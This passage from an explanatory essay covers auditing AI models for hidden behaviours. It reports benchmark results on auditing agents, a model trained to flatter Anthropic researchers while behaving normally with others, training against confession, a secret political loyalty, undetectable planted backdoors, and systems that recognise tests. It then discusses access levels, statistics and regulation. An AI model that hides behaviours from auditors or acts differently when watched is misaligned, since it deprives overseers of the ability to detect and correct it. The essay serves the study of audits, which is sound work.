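| Chat, plus many automatic prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatic prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatic prompts that make the model finish a partly written answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
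| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

One behaviour closely resembled Volkswagen's. The model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

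Access to the model's internals was of limited help. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the agent often failed to use a tool well or could not tell useful evidence from noise. The change meant to make models honest also led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, so these results do not show that internal access is useless.

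How the models were trained mattered as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on easy models would be overconfident when auditing a developer that had tried hard to hide something.

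Some audits may also fail through little fault of the auditor, because the model barely shows the behaviour being looked for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check for this on 13 smaller models from the same benchmark. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified original. Only seven passed, and the paper's own method, which involves a limited amount of retraining, worked on all seven. The success rates above come from larger models, however, and all of those showed their behaviours more strongly than the original did.

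### False alarms

The scoring in *AuditBench* is lenient, because an agent counts as successful even with one right guess and nine wrong ones. A real auditor who published ten accusations against a company, nine of them false, would soon lose credibility.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measures how often an AI auditor accuses an innocent model. The auditor read answers from an unmodified model and had to describe its hidden behaviour or conclude that it had none. The auditor cleared the model 8 per cent of the time under one prompt, which did not let the model deny having a goal, and 49 and 53 per cent of the time under two others. Most of the false accusations were vague, such as that the model wanted to keep users engaged.

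A false-alarm rate like this matters most when hidden aims are rare. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit correctly flags 58 per cent of those and wrongly flags 47 per cent of the rest. These rates come from different experiments, so the calculation is only an illustration. The audit would flag 29 models correctly and about 446 wrongly, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged models would have a hidden aim. It might still be a useful first screen if someone then checked each flagged model by other means, as California's regulator did with the repaired cars.

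### How much an auditor may see

Auditors usually have black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current outside evaluations. White-box access also lets auditors inspect the model's internals, including its activations, and retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to information such as training data, documents and internal test results.

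*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they also help show what an auditor could learn about a chatbot that avoids discussing a massacre. The last two columns apply the levels to that case.

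| Level | What the auditor gets | How it could expose censorship | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a version without harmlessness training; the system prompt and a list of topics excluded from training | Comparing the versions, and reading the prompt and the list | A rare trigger, or a false list |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probability of each word and details of internal tests | Retraining the model to see whether it can discuss the subject after all | A trigger that retraining does not disturb |
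| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, a breakdown of the training data, safety-training examples and full internal reports | Reading the prompts the company trained the model to refuse | Records the company leaves out, or a flaw too well hidden to find |

A company's documents may be more useful than its model's weights for detecting censorship. An auditor could spend weeks studying activations to learn what she could read in a minute in a file of refusal prompts. But she depends on the company to hand over the right file. Comparing the file with the model's behaviour would help her check that it is the right one, as would a hash of the training records taken before anyone knew there would be an audit.

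More access brings more risk of leaks. Someone who can retrain a model can learn how to defeat its safeguards, and word probabilities can reveal trade secrets about its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with contracts and by keeping the weights on their own computers. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". As of January 2026, outside evaluators did not seem to have tried full white-box access on any model with private weights. The embedded evaluators described earlier have since gained wider access to internal information.

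How much auditors can do with access depends on how much time they have. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer audit is that the company may change the model before releasing it.

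### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor holds $n$ conversations with a model and sees no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in a fraction $r$ of conversations, the chance of seeing nothing would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 conversations with no sign of a behaviour, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it appears in fewer than one in a thousand. That would rule out a chatbot that routinely favours one party, but a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million would go undetected about 99.7 per cent of the time. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that behaviour would appear about ten times daily.

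The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Volkswagen's cars could have passed 3,000 laboratory tests and still exceeded emissions limits on the road.

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer could plant flaws in a model that no feasible inspection can find. Auditors should therefore report what they looked for and did not find, without certifying that nothing is hidden.

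Training data may reveal problems that auditors can't find by testing the finished model. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits never exposed a model's secret loyalty to a politician until the auditors knew whom it favoured, whereas checking the training data worked better. An auditor who could only converse with a company's model would have to guess the beneficiary from among the company's many owners, customers and political allies.

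### Tests that need no permission

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies that found DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and promoting the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. Researchers abroad can run this kind of test even where the state ordered the censorship and would never compel an audit.

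A refusal can have several causes, and a well-designed test can rule some of them out. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square in 200 different ways, then ask matching questions about Gwangju, where South Korean soldiers killed protesters in 1980. If the chatbot refuses 180 of the first set and four of the second, the test rules out a crude filter for the word "massacre" and general caution about violence, since either would have blocked both sets.

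The training text may still have contained too little about 1989. To check, the researcher can ask in English, where plenty of material exists, and compare the answers with those of other models. If the weights are public, she can also briefly retrain a copy on unrelated questions, to undo some of the refusal training, and see whether it now discusses the massacre. If it does, the model already had the information, and she would have strong evidence that someone trained it to refuse. Like the cryptographers in 2007, though, she would not know who had decided this or why.

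Slanted answers need a different comparison. A researcher could invent a tax plan and ask the chatbot to assess it 400 times as the plan of one party and 400 times as the plan of its rival. Readers who cannot see the party names then judge which answer in each pair is kinder. If the chatbot is neutral, each party should come out ahead about half the time, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025.$$

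If one party came out ahead in 60 per cent of the pairs, the result would be four standard errors from neutral, which would almost never happen by chance. Since the plan is the same each time, the difference must come from the party's name. But the slant might have come from the training text rather than a decision by the company.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests don't have to be adapted to each system, so auditors can use the same procedure to compare many companies' products. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but that guarantee doesn't hold if the system can recognise the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by using ordinary accounts, presenting themselves as different kinds of user, and keeping some questions secret. They should also repeat the test, since a company can change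 a system prompt overnight.

### How often anyone checks alignment research

Outsiders can also audit research claims. If a paper reports that a method removes a dangerous behaviour, an independent team can repeat the experiment or try to make the behaviour return. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie looked for references to such checks in ten alignment papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim.

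Ten papers are too few to give a precise figure. When a survey finds no cases among $n$ papers, the method Navaie used puts the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval at

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

For ten papers this limit is 27.8 per cent, so up to that share of alignment papers might cite an independent check. If the full study covers 30 papers and again finds none that do, the limit will fall to about 11 per cent.

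The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in reading the papers, which Navaie classified alone. The measure also makes the field look worse than it is, because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own results. Other teams usually start work after reading it. Counting the checks that appeared in the following two years would be fairer.

The same pilot found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously. Four reported worst-case results or the results of deliberate attacks. Only one met the standard for openness, and only one met the standard for reporting all its results.

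Navaie also scored eight well-known papers against the eight principles of the ECAISA code, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if the paper met the standard. Navaie's text says that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers. The published averages are different:

| Type of research | Papers | Independent verification | Structured account of uncertainty |
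|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human preferences | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attack testing and safety evaluation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight papers average about 0.6 for independent verification, which is low but not near zero. Navaie chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of research, so the scores are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83 per cent of the ratings.

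Outside reviewers need more than code to check a result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but only 38 per cent came with the random starting values or detailed records needed to reproduce a run. These systems are not safety methods, but reviewers would face the same problem if an alignment team published code without this information.

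Navaie proposes choosing some important safety claims by lottery for independent testing, so that a laboratory cannot escape testing by understating the importance of its strongest claims. Funders could pay for this by reserving 5 to 10 per cent of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Even a modest lottery would make detection more likely, but it would cover only claims that a laboratory had published or submitted for funding, so a company could avoid it by keeping its methods private.

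### Who can compel an audit

A company with something to hide will not volunteer for a thorough audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to get independent audits. The value of these audits depends on what the auditors may see and who pays them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with accountants, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy could also miss a slanted chatbot if the policy covers only catastrophes.

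The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access or breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros. If the chance of detection were 2 per cent, that fine would deter only violations worth less than 12 million euros to the company.

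The Commission can use these powers to check whether a company obeys the Act or to investigate "systemic" risks, which include harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice. A chatbot that secretly campaigned for a party might pose such a risk, but one that declined to discuss a massacre probably would not, so private researchers would have to expose it.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could give its auditor a week of black-box access and still claim to have complied. Volkswagen confessed when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market, but the accord gives nobody comparable power over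 an AI model.
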